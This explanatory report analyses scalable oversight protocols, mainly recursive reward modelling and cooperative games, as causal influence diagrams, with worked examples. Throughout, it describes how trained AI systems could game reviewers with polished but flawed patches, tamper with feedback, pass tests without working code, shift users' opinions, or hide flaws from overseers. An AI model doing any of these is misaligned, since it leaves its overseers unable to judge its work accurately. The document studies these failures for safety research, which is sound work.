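# Scalable Oversight Protocols as Causal Influence Diagrams, and What They Assume About the Overseer

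## What is a scalable oversight protocol, and how does a causal influence diagram describe one?

A scalable oversight protocol is a procedure for supervising an AI system whose work people cannot judge well on their own. Developers train many AI systems on scores from a person, or from a model that predicts the person's scores, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works only as far as the scores are accurate. A scalable oversight protocol gives the person help from other AI systems, in the hope that the scores stay accurate when the work is too hard for the person to judge alone.

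A causal influence diagram is a graph of such an arrangement. It shows what an AI decides, what it knows when it decides, and what its reward depends on. The graph alone is enough to infer some of what training will or will not encourage.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much a person can contribute to the training. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether it succeeded. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot tell good work from bad because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle to notice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons why a task might be this hard to judge. The output may be highly technical, like machine code, or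 very complex, like a folded protein. Its effects may also arrive late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

The term "scalable oversight" comes from Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 about making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues shifted the focus to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer should manage with far fewer resources than the system it oversees, and without reproducing that system's reasoning. Three proposals dominate the literature.

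In recursive reward modelling (Leike et al.), a person's feedback trains a reward model, which predicts what the person would approve of. The reward model's scores then train an agent. That agent helps the person evaluate the work of the next, more capable agent, and the procedure repeats.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. Only the winner receives a reward, so each system has a reason to expose the flaws in its opponent's case.

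In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has an existing AI answer them, and combines the answers. The combined answer becomes the training target for a stronger AI, which can answer the easier questions in the next round.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes recursive reward modelling and amplification as splitting a hard evaluation into pieces that people can supervise and recombine, while debate relies on an adversary. All three remain research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production. Oversight in deployment is usually much simpler. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to "consultancy", the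 baseline that researchers compare debate with, in which one model gives an answer and one person decides whether to accept it. A diagram is easiest to learn on a simple case like this.

### The parts of a diagram

An AI might be trained to fix bugs. It submits a patch, a small change to a program, and is rewarded if a human reviewer approves it. The AI can write a plain patch or a polished one with tidy formatting and a confident explanation. In this example, the polished patches are correct less often.

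| Patch | Chance it is correct | Chance of approval if correct | Chance of approval if flawed | Expected approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Polished | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The last column follows from the others. The plain patch gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the polished one gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. Training on approval therefore favours the polished patch, which is less likely to be correct. The reviewer does approve correct patches of either kind more often than flawed ones, but polish raises the approval rate much more for flawed patches (0.3 to 0.7) than for correct ones (0.8 to 0.9).

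Four nodes are enough to draw this:

```
[patch] ---> (correctness) ---> (impression) ---> {approval}
   |                                 ^
   +---------------------------------+
```

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) define the syntax in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A *decision node* is something the agent chooses, and the modeller supplies no probabilities for it. Here it is the patch, shown in square brackets. A *utility node* holds a number, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its utility nodes. Here the only one is approval, shown in braces. Every other node is a *chance node*, whose probability distribution depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. Correctness depends on the patch alone. The reviewer's impression depends on the patch and on its correctness, since flaws leave traces in the code that a reader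 may notice. The impression is either favourable or unfavourable, with the approval probabilities from the table. Approval is 1 if the impression is favourable and 0 if not.

An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The drawing above has none, so its AI picks a kind of patch without observing anything first. If the AI first read a bug report, the report would be another chance node, with an information link into the patch. The bug's difficulty would be a further node, with arrows to the report and to correctness but no link into the patch. The AI could then guess the difficulty from the report without observing it, which makes difficulty a *latent variable* for the AI.

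A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each of the agent's options for every combination of things the agent might observe. The agent in the patch example observes nothing, so its policy is a single number, the probability *p* of submitting a polished patch. Expected approval is 0.65 + 0.15*p*, and the share of correct patches is 0.70 − 0.20*p*. The optimal policy maximizes expected approval, so it sets *p* to 1. A training process that starts at *p* = 0 and finds this policy will raise approval from 65% to 80% and lower the share of correct patches from 70% to 50%.

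The diagram is only the graph, and the table is separate. The same graph could go with quite different numbers, including numbers for a reviewer who is unaffected by polish. This separation makes the method useful, because people who design a training scheme often know what can affect what long before they know by how much.

In a *multi-agent diagram*, two or more agents make decisions, and each decision and utility node belongs to one of them. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, gives the example of a shop and a customer. The shop knows its stock level when it sets a price. The customer knows the price, and how much they want the product, when they decide whether to buy. Each has its own utility node. Because each agent's best policy depends on the other's, the analyst looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing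 only its own.

### From decision analysis to AI incentives

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s as a compact alternative to decision trees, which grow exponentially with the number of variables. Howard and Matheson set out the method in a chapter of a 1984 collection, and Koller and Milch extended it to several agents in 2003. The diagrams were meant to help people make good decisions. Arrows between chance nodes recorded which variables carried information about which others, and did not have to be causal.

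Between 2019 and 2021, Everitt and several co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, changed influence diagrams in two ways. They required every arrow except the information links to represent causal influence in Judea Pearl's sense, so that an arrow is a claim about what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. They also used the diagrams to work out what an agent that already optimises well has an incentive to know and to control. The 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues answered this for a single decision. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrammed the main safety proposals of the time, including reward modelling, debate and amplification. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) supplied the definitions and proofs in the form that later work uses. Some terms changed over this period,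 and older papers use "observation incentive" for what is now called value of information.

### Missing arrows

An arrow means that one variable can directly affect another, by any amount including zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct effect, whatever numbers the model uses. In the shop example, no arrow runs from the customer's desire to the shop's profit, because once the customer has bought or walked away, how much they wanted the product makes no difference to the profit.

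The patch diagram has no arrow from correctness to approval, so whether the patch is correct can affect the reward only through the reviewer's impression. If the patch causes a crash next month, the reward is not revoked. The diagram also has no arrow directly from the patch to approval, which means the AI cannot, for instance, edit the file in which the training system stores the verdicts. Both omissions are claims about the world, and either could be false. If a coding agent has write access to the directory containing that file, the second claim is false, and every conclusion that depends on it is unsupported.

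According to Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, a directed path should run from one node to another exactly when an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. Observed correlations are not enough to determine where the arrows belong. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues show two diagrams that fit the same joint probabilities under every policy, although only one has an arrow from a certain variable to the utility. If that influence is real, the diagram without the arrow hides an incentive that the agent has. The modeller therefore needs to know how the system works. Much of this knowledge is available in a training scheme, because the designers' own choices determine many of the causal relations.

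In diagrams of oversight, the arrow that most often has to be absent is the one from the truth to the reward, because a training objective can depend directly only on what its designers observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same report and no measurement of sunshine. They can reward an answer about the wind for being correct but can't do the same for an answer about sunshine, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the utility node. The paper's second example is about judging whether code is correct. It includes the evaluator as a node and shows two versions of the diagram, one with an arrow from correctness to the evaluator and one without. The patch reviewer falls between these two versions. There is an arrow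 from correctness to the reviewer's impression, but it represents traces in the code, which are faint in a polished patch. The reviewer approves 90% of correct polished patches and 70% of flawed ones.

### The overseer as a chance node

The diagram models the reviewer as a chance node, labelled "impression", rather than as an agent. The node assigns a fixed probability of a favourable impression to each kind of patch, correct or flawed. The modelled reviewer therefore has no aims, does not anticipate the AI's strategy, and does not become warier after repeatedly seeing good-looking patches that break the build.

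Most diagrams of oversight represent people's behaviour with chance nodes. Everitt and colleagues do this for the user's feedback in reward modelling and the judge's verdict in debate. They also include the earlier AI assistants of recursive reward modelling in the process that generates the feedback. They write that they could have drawn those assistants as agents, but that this complicated the picture without adding much insight. In their diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which a person and an AI pursue a goal that only the person knows, the human's actions are decision nodes. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers are also agents, with their own limits on what they can observe, but usually stay implicit in these diagrams. *The Oversight Game* (2025) draws a similar contrast between debate, where the human is a passive judge, and its own model,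 where the human is a strategic player.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) models an adversary's response first as a chance node and then as a decision, using an example in which a state sends a message meant to deter an attack. The state faces an ordinary optimisation problem when the response is a chance node. Making the response a decision with its own utility turns the example into a game, which has eight equilibria with the numbers used in the paper.

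The patch example changes just as much if the reviewer is an agent who sees the kind of patch, forms the same impression as before, and then decides whether to approve. Suppose the reviewer gets +1 for approving a correct patch, −2 for approving a flawed one, and 0 for rejecting. Approving is then better than rejecting only if the patch is correct with probability above two thirds. A plain patch that makes a favourable impression is correct with probability 0.56/0.65, or about 0.86, so the reviewer approves it. A polished patch that makes a favourable impression is correct with probability 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56, which is too low. The reviewer therefore rejects every polished patch, and the AI's best response is to send plain ones, which are approved 65% of the time.

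So the failure in the original example comes partly from the table and partly from the assumption that the reviewer follows a fixed rule. Giving the reviewer aims instead of a fixed rule is not enough to fix it. A reviewer who counted a wrongly approved patch as −1 would approve any patch with a better than even chance of being correct, and so would still approve polished patches, whose chance is 0.56. The game also has more than one equilibrium. In another, the reviewer rejects everything, and the AI sends polished patches anyway because it has nothing to lose.

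Which diagram is better depends on the training scheme. Irving and colleagues expect a trained predictor of human verdicts to judge most debates, because human time is expensive. If developers freeze that predictor, a fixed response rule describes it exactly. The same rule oversimplifies a person who works with the AI for months and remembers past interactions, because it leaves out their main defence, the ability to change how they respond.

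### Instrumental control incentives

In the patch example, the agent can raise approval by writing correct code, which its designers want, or by impressing the reviewer in other ways, which they do not want. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which covers both cases. The agent has this incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, the utility it can expect given what it observes would change if X took the value that some other decision *d* would have given it, while the agent's actual decision stayed in place everywhere else. In plainer terms, the agent's effect on X matters to its reward. The incentive is "instrumental" because X is a means, so the agent gains by controlling it whether or not anyone would say the agent cares about X.

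With the numbers in the table, the optimal policy submits a polished patch and has an expected approval of 0.80. If the patch kept its polish but had the correctness that a plain patch would have had, expected approval would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. This differs from 0.80, so the AI has an instrumental control incentive on correctness. If only the impression were replaced with the one a plain patch would have made, expected approval would be 0.65 rather than 0.80, so the AI also has an instrumental control incentive on the impression.

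Diagrams are useful because a theorem lets us find the variables that could have an instrumental control incentive without knowing any numerical values. In a diagram with one decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path, following the arrows, leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Correctness meets this criterion through the path patch → correctness → impression → approval, and the impression meets it through patch → impression → approval.

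The proof has two halves. The first shows that there is no incentive without such a path. If no such path exists, then either no path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to the utility. In the first case, changing the decision does not change X, so the substitution has no effect. In the second, the substitution may change X but not the utility. Either way, the substitution leaves the expected utility unchanged, whatever probabilities the modeller assigns.

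For the other half of the proof, suppose that a path does exist. To show that the incentive can then appear, let the decision be 0 or 1, let every node along the path copy the node before it, and set everything off the path to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, every later node on the path is also 0, and the agent's expected utility falls from 1 to 0. These numbers fit the graph and produce the incentive, so the graph alone cannot rule it out.

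If the diagram is right, a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that the graph permits one. Suppose the diagram stays the same but the reviewer now approves 80% of polished patches whether or not they work, with the rest of the table unchanged. Polished patches are still optimal, but giving them the correctness of plain patches would no longer raise their approval. The incentive on correctness is therefore gone, even though every arrow remains. (The arrow into the impression is still needed for plain patches.) Everitt and colleagues list this among the limitations of their 2019 paper, noting that the graph can overestimate incentives. They expect exact cancellations like this to be rare, by analogy with a known result about statistical dependence in causal graphs. However, a nonzero incentive may still be too small to matter.

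The outcome of the patch example depends on the sizes of the incentives, which the graph doesn't show. An imaginary patch that looks plain but is as likely to be correct as the polished one would win approval with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so polish alone adds 0.25 to the probability of approval. Raising the polished patch's chance of being correct from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 0.04, so the wanted incentive to make the patch correct exists but is much weaker than the incentive to polish it.

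An instrumental control incentive on an overseer's impression does not prove manipulation. Suppose training made the reviewer immune to polish, with approval at 0.8 for correct patches and 0.3 for flawed ones regardless of finish. Expected approval would be 0.65 for the plain patch and 0.55 for the polished one, so the AI would send the better, plain patch. One could then delete the arrow from patch to impression, but the impression would still meet the criterion because the honest route to approval also runs through it. Any AI that earns its reward by persuading someone, fairly or not, will have this incentive. Manipulation depends on the route by which the decision reaches the impression, which the criterion doesn't distinguish because it applies to nodes. Even true statements leave room for manipulation, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* observes that the framing of truthful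 evidence can shape how a person interprets it.

The criterion is most useful when a designer can remove a path entirely. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to shift opinions. If the reward is instead the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, the path through the user's opinions disappears. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its predictions also reflect the effect of earlier posts, the path returns, and the diagram would not show it.

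A more recent application is *MONA* (2025), a training method that optimises an agent's actions one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval to account for later consequences. By the path criterion, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval of that step, so it has no reason to pursue multi-step schemes to earn reward later. The incentive still extends to anything in the overseer that the current action can affect.

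The definition excludes two cases. First, an agent may benefit from a change it cannot bring about. The patch-writing AI would do better with an easier bug, but no path leads from the patch to the bug's difficulty, so the AI has no incentive to control it. Second, training may change a variable that plays no part in earning reward. If polished patches are longer and take maintainers more time next year, the optimal policy will always waste that time. But maintenance time has no path to approval, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The absence of an incentive on a variable therefore means only that the agent has no use for it, not that the agent will leave it unharmed.

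### What the overseer would gain from seeing

The companion concept is *value of information*, which a variable has for a decision if the best expected utility is strictly higher with an information link from that variable to the decision than without one. The idea comes from Howard's 1966 work. It applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, since nobody can observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

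Value of information also has a graphical test. The test adds a link from the variable to the decision, then checks whether the variable could still provide information about a utility that the decision affects, given everything else the agent observes. The 2019 paper on single decisions illustrates this with a system that recommends a calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count. Knowing physical activity would help, but the system cannot observe it, so the step count is useful as a proxy. The tracker's estimate of walking distance adds nothing, because it is computed from the step count, which the system already has. As with control, the graph can rule out value of information whatever the probabilities and utilities are, but otherwise it can show only that it is possible.

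An overseer drawn as a chance node has no decision or utility, and therefore no value of information. Analysing what the reviewer would gain from seeing something requires drawing the reviewer as an agent, with the payoffs used above: +1 for approving a correct patch, −2 for approving a flawed one, and 0 for rejecting. If the AI's policy is held fixed, the reviewer's decision is the only one left to analyse.

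If the AI sends plain patches, the reviewer does best by following the impression, and expects 0.56 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.38 per patch. A reviewer who could see correctness directly would approve exactly the correct patches and expect 0.70, so the value of that information is 0.32. If the AI sends polished patches, a reviewer without further information does best by rejecting them all, for 0. Seeing correctness would raise this to 0.50, so the value of information is 0.50. A reviewer who kept using the original response rule would lose 0.25 per polished patch on average. In this example, seeing correctness is worth more when the AI's choice makes the impression less informative.

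The graph helps sort which observations, short of the truth itself, could be useful to a reviewer. The patch's line count has no value of information for a reviewer who already has the patch open, for the same reason that the walking distance had none. A test run can have value because its result depends on correctness in ways that reading the code does not reveal. Friedl and colleagues describe such a gain in terms of the diagram. Astronomers had inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained latent to them until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, which added a parent to his decision node.

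Scalable oversight protocols try to do the same for the overseer. An assistant's report, an opponent's rebuttal and the answer to an easier question are all new parents of the overseer's judgement, and each is useful only if it gives the overseer new information about the truth. A new parent may also give the AI under training another way to influence that judgement. For example, a test result depends on the patch, so once the reviewer consults it, the diagram contains the path patch → test result → impression → approval. The AI then has an incentive to control the test result, which it can do by writing code that works or code that passes the tests without working.

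## How is recursive reward modelling drawn, and what does it assume about the user?

In reward modelling, unlike in the patch example, the AI acts over many steps, and a learned model stands between the person's opinion and the reward. Everitt and colleagues draw this in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* by adding nodes to the standard diagram of reinforcement learning.

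In the standard diagram, the environment is in a state Sᵢ at each step i. The learning agent observes the state, takes an action Aᵢ, and so helps to determine the next state. Each state yields a reward Rᵢ, and the agent maximises the sum of the rewards. This requires a designer who can write down what every state is worth. Reward modelling does without that by adding the user's preferences, H, and pieces of feedback, Dᵢ. The feedback might be ratings, demonstrations, or choices between two attempts. Two equations connect the new nodes to the old ones:

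```
Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ ; H)
Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)
```

G is the data-generation process, which covers everything between the agent's behaviour and a recorded piece of feedback: the user watches, forms a view and presses a button. M is the reward model, which scores the current state using all the feedback so far. The part of the diagram that links the first action to the next reward looks like this, with dots for the information link:

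```
(preferences) ---> (feedback 1) --------------------+
                      ^                             |
                      |                             v
(state 1) .....> [action 1] ---> (state 2) ---> {reward 2}
```

The drawing leaves out the arrows from state 1 to feedback 1 and state 2. The reward model has no node because it only turns feedback and a state into a number. The user's preferences do need a node, because they are the common cause that makes one piece of feedback informative about the next. Without them, the graph would imply that two opinions from the same user about the same behaviour are statistically independent.

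Preferences affect the reward only through feedback, because the diagram has no arrow from preferences to reward. Suppose one user wants code that works and another wants code that looks as if it works. If neither can tell the two kinds of code apart, they give the same feedback and so train the same agent.

No arrow runs into the preferences either. The diagram therefore assumes that nothing the agent does changes what the user wants, and that all the feedback reflects one fixed set of preferences. A recommender system that earns clicks by shifting its users' opinions violates this assumption.

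### Feedback tampering

The agent's first action can affect the second reward through two paths. In the first, action 1 → state 2 → reward 2, the agent changes the world into something that the reward model scores highly. In the second, action 1 → feedback 1 → reward 2, the agent changes how the reward model scores. Diagrams with more steps also contain longer versions of the second path, such as action 1 → state 2 → feedback 2 → reward 3.

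Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse *feedback tampering*, in which an agent influences the feedback that trains its reward model so that its reward rises without a matching benefit to the user. The agent might ask the user a leading question, submit favourable ratings of its own work, or stop the user from giving feedback while a mistake in the reward model still increases its reward. Feedback tampering differs from *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward model without influencing how the model is trained.

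In their example, an agent on a grid can carry rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user may or may not want each kind of object. The agent can visit an expert, who reports the user's preferences correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. The reward model uses the report of whichever one the agent visits as if it were correct. If there is one rock and one diamond, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the user, an agent that asks the expert collects only what the user wants, and its reward and the user's benefit both average 1. An agent that asks the fool collects both objects and gets a reward of 2, while the user's benefit averages 0.

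Designers can't delete the arrow from action to feedback, because feedback about behaviour has to depend on the behaviour. They could stop collecting feedback and freeze the reward model, so that later actions couldn't affect it through feedback. But a frozen reward model keeps its mistakes. In a 2018 Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, an agent trained on a frozen reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its game score collapsed. Continuing feedback lets the user correct such gaming, but it also gives the agent an incentive to influence the user. Everitt and Hutter propose designs that keep the feedback and remove the incentive to tamper with it.

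### When the person is a player

One alternative is to let the reward depend directly on the preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, and the robot has to infer the reward function from the human's actions.

In the diagram of this game, an information link runs from the human's preferences to the human's decisions, and an arrow runs directly from the preferences to every reward. The robot never sees the rewards. It would gain nothing by fooling the human, because its reward depends on what the human actually wants. Apart from the practical effects of the human's actions, the robot can gain from influencing them only by making them more informative. Such influence is usually harmless, though Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent seeking information might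 interrogate its user by force.

Because the human is also a player, they have a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that θ is above one half and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that interprets this as near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. The reward modelling diagram cannot represent this choice, because its user is a chance node that responds according to G.

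The robot in this game needs an accurate account of how people's actions reflect their preferences. It never observes those preferences, so it can't learn the account by checking its guesses against them. The designer has to supply the account, and may get it wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two such mistakes and proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that overlooks a person's attempts to teach does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is teaching.

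For years researchers could solve only very small games of this kind. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a Minecraft-like building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Working with a simulated builder, it cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from about 200 to 158, and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. It also reduced the work for real players. But the simulated builder followed a fixed policy, so during training the human was a chance node again. The researchers could implement the arrow from goal to reward because they had chosen the goal houses and could count the correct blocks. There is no comparable record of what a user wants from a research paper. A user's preferences may also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from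 round to round, and proves limits on how well an assistant can learn when those preferences adapt to its behaviour.

### The recursion

The recursion starts with an agent A₁, whose task is simple enough for the user to judge alone. After that, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent Aₖ. The helper might summarise a long document, look up relevant facts, check one aspect of the work, or interpret Aₖ's internal computations. The overseer of Aₖ is the user together with these assistants.

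One of Leike and colleagues' examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A user would need days to read each draft, so assistants, which write none of the novel themselves, summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose.

In recursive reward modelling, the user splits up the *evaluation*. The learning agent does the whole task and can use any method, including ones no human would have thought of. People often think the user splits the novel into chapters and has a different agent write each one. This misreading is understandable, because Leike and colleagues class their method as a form of iterated amplification, which usually does split up the task. Some experiments split up both the task and the evaluation. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided the summarising of whole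 novels into smaller summarising tasks, then used the models trained on those to help people judge summaries of larger parts.

Leike and colleagues also describe the recursion with the logical formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which means "there is an x such that, for every y, φ holds". Here x is a plan by the learning agent, y is an objection by an assistant, and φ(x, y) is the user's judgement that the plan survives the objection. A good plan survives every objection. The user only has to judge the plan against the objection, not find either one. Each further level of assistants adds another quantifier ("for every" or "there is").

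### What folding the assistants into G hides

Everitt and colleagues fold the earlier agents into G, so their diagram of recursive reward modelling is the same as the diagram of plain reward modelling. It therefore doesn't show whether the user has no assistants or a hierarchy of fifty.

Folding the assistants into G loses no information about the learning agent's own incentives as long as the assistants no longer change. A fixed policy is a set of conditional probabilities, so we can average over the reports an assistant might write and get a single distribution of feedback for each piece of work. However, Leike and colleagues expect that in practice it may make more sense to train all the agents together, perhaps as copies of a single model. The assistants then adapt to the learning agent during training, so G is no longer fixed.

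The two-level diagram below, which is original to this report, separates the assistant from G. In it, a learning agent (L) writes a research paper. An assistant (A) reads all of it and writes a report. The user has time to check only an excerpt, and judges both the report and the paper.

```
[paper: L] ....> [report: A] ---> (verdict on report) ---> {reward: A}
    |                 |
    |                 +---------> (verdict on paper) ----> {reward: L}
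    |                                     ^
    +---> (excerpt) ----------------------+
```

The excerpt also affects the verdict on the report, and the user's preferences affect both verdicts. Each verdict represents both the user's feedback and the reward model trained on it.

The learning agent can now earn reward along the path paper → report → verdict on paper, either by writing a paper that deserves a good report or by writing one whose flaws this assistant tends to miss. The folded diagram includes both in its single arrow from action to feedback.

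The new diagram also shows the assistant's objective. The assistant is rewarded for a favourable verdict on its report, whatever the verdict on the paper. Suppose the designers instead reward it whenever the user rejects the paper, as they might if they wanted it to search hard for objections. That adds an arrow from the verdict on the paper to the assistant's reward, which gives the assistant an incentive to get good papers rejected. Folding the recursion back up gives the same diagram for both schemes. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, fully unrolls the recursion into a tree of people and models, and calls it "a very open question" whether the whole tree would do what people want. Hubinger warns that if the models have objectives that depend on the tree's final output, they may compete for control of it.

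Folding also hides what information the assistants have. The assistant in the drawing reads the paper but not the laboratory's raw data, so its report can expose an error in the argument but can't reveal that the authors invented a measurement. Designers could fix this with an information link from the data to the report, but the folded diagram has no node to attach it to. If the user could take in the whole paper, a report based on the paper alone would have no value of information, for the same reason that the patch's line count had none. Such a report is useful only because the user's time and attention are limited, so a diagram has to represent that limit explicitly, as the excerpt does here.

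Shared errors are harder to draw. If the learning agent and the assistant come from the same base model, they may both believe the same false claim, and the assistant will endorse the paper's mistake. A diagram can represent this by adding a *mechanism node* for each agent's policy and drawing the base model as their common cause, with an arrow into each.

The size of the problem depends on how much the assistants' errors overlap. Suppose two assistants each accept 10% of false claims. A false claim gets past both 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 10% of the time if they make the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in models' outputs, which would give about 3.3% in this example. Reading the models' internal representations instead of their text reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%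 of false claims, but only because this method was more accurate, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Using a different kind of judge may not reduce this correlation much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading against written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

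### Can the reward model learn what the user wants?

Leike and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They reason that most people can learn what others want, and that machine learning already works for concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture look like a cat.

Atari games allow a simple test of this assumption because the learned reward can be compared with the true score. In the 2018 experiments, reward models for nine games were trained on people's choices between clips of play. The learned reward followed the true score closely in *Beamrider*, *Hero* and *Q\*bert*, and poorly in *Private Eye*, *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The assumption can therefore fail even when the user's goal is as simple as a high score. When it fails, the agent becomes skilled at something the user did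 not want, and for tasks such as writing research papers or novels, there is no true score to reveal the error.

This assumption matters more with recursion. At higher levels, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and the assistants fill in more of the detail. Each assistant learned its task from a reward model, so a misunderstanding at one level becomes part of the feedback at the level above.

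### Is evaluation easier than production?

The other stated assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a route, but checking a proposed route is quick.

They concede that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it. They argue that it holds again once the user asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. This argument fails in the network example when the user asks whether a round trip exists and the agent answers "no". The agent can explain a "yes" by giving a route, but no known kind of proof for "no" is always short enough to check. A user who accepts "no"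 without a proof rewards the agent for saying it whether or not a route exists.

Language models often check answers better than they produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that this may be partly because a check can come down to choosing between "true" and "false", while an answer requires a whole sequence of words. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the difference is larger in creative work, where a writer has to search for something both good and new. In such work a check gives only an approximate judgement of quality, so choosing the highest-rated draft improves quality on average but doesn't guarantee that any particular choice is good.

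This evidence mostly concerns a single model that both produces outputs and checks them. In recursive reward modelling, a user with weaker assistants has to check a stronger agent, so the advantage of checking over producing must be larger than the gap in ability. *The Future of Facts* is somewhat encouraging because it finds that models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own even when they can't match them. The important question is how large a gap this can bridge, which the assumption as stated doesn't specify.

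The user also has to decide which aspects to check. Leike and colleagues say the list must be exhaustive, because the agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If the novel's assistants check plot, grammar, characters and prose, but nobody checks originality, the agent can earn full marks by copying a good book. Writing the list requires the user to produce something, not just judge it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models are better at judging a given answer than at listing all the acceptable ones, and that the tests they write reject correct alternatives. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions, but this depends on the second agent noticing what is missing.

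### Are the assistants already trustworthy?

The recursion also requires each level's assistants to be trustworthy before the next level begins. Leike and colleagues compare the argument to a proof by induction. If the first agent does what the user wants, and each trustworthy agent makes it possible to train a trustworthy successor, then the whole hierarchy is trustworthy. They leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next.

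In a simple model of the protocol, an agent that reviews experiments helps to train one that writes research papers, which helps to train one that plans research programmes, and so on. Suppose that at every level the user's own mistakes make 2% of evaluations wrong, and each percentage point of error at the level below adds *c* percentage points. If *c* is 0.5, the error rate rises from 2% to 3% and then 3.5%, and never exceeds 4%. If *c* is 1.5, it rises from 2% to 5%, 9.5% and then 16.3% at the fourth level. The protocol can therefore tolerate imperfect assistants if *c* is below 1, but otherwise the error rate keeps growing as levels are added.

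Leike and colleagues hope to reduce errors by using several assistants at once and by training agents to look for mistakes. Using several assistants helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Training agents to look for mistakes helps only if they report what they find, and a user who could verify this alone would not have needed the assistant. Suppose the reviewing agent has learned that users like favourable reviews, so it doesn't mention a faulty control experiment. The user approves the paper, and the approval trains the agent that wrote it, which then becomes the assistant for the next level.

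## How is debate drawn, and what does it assume about the judge?

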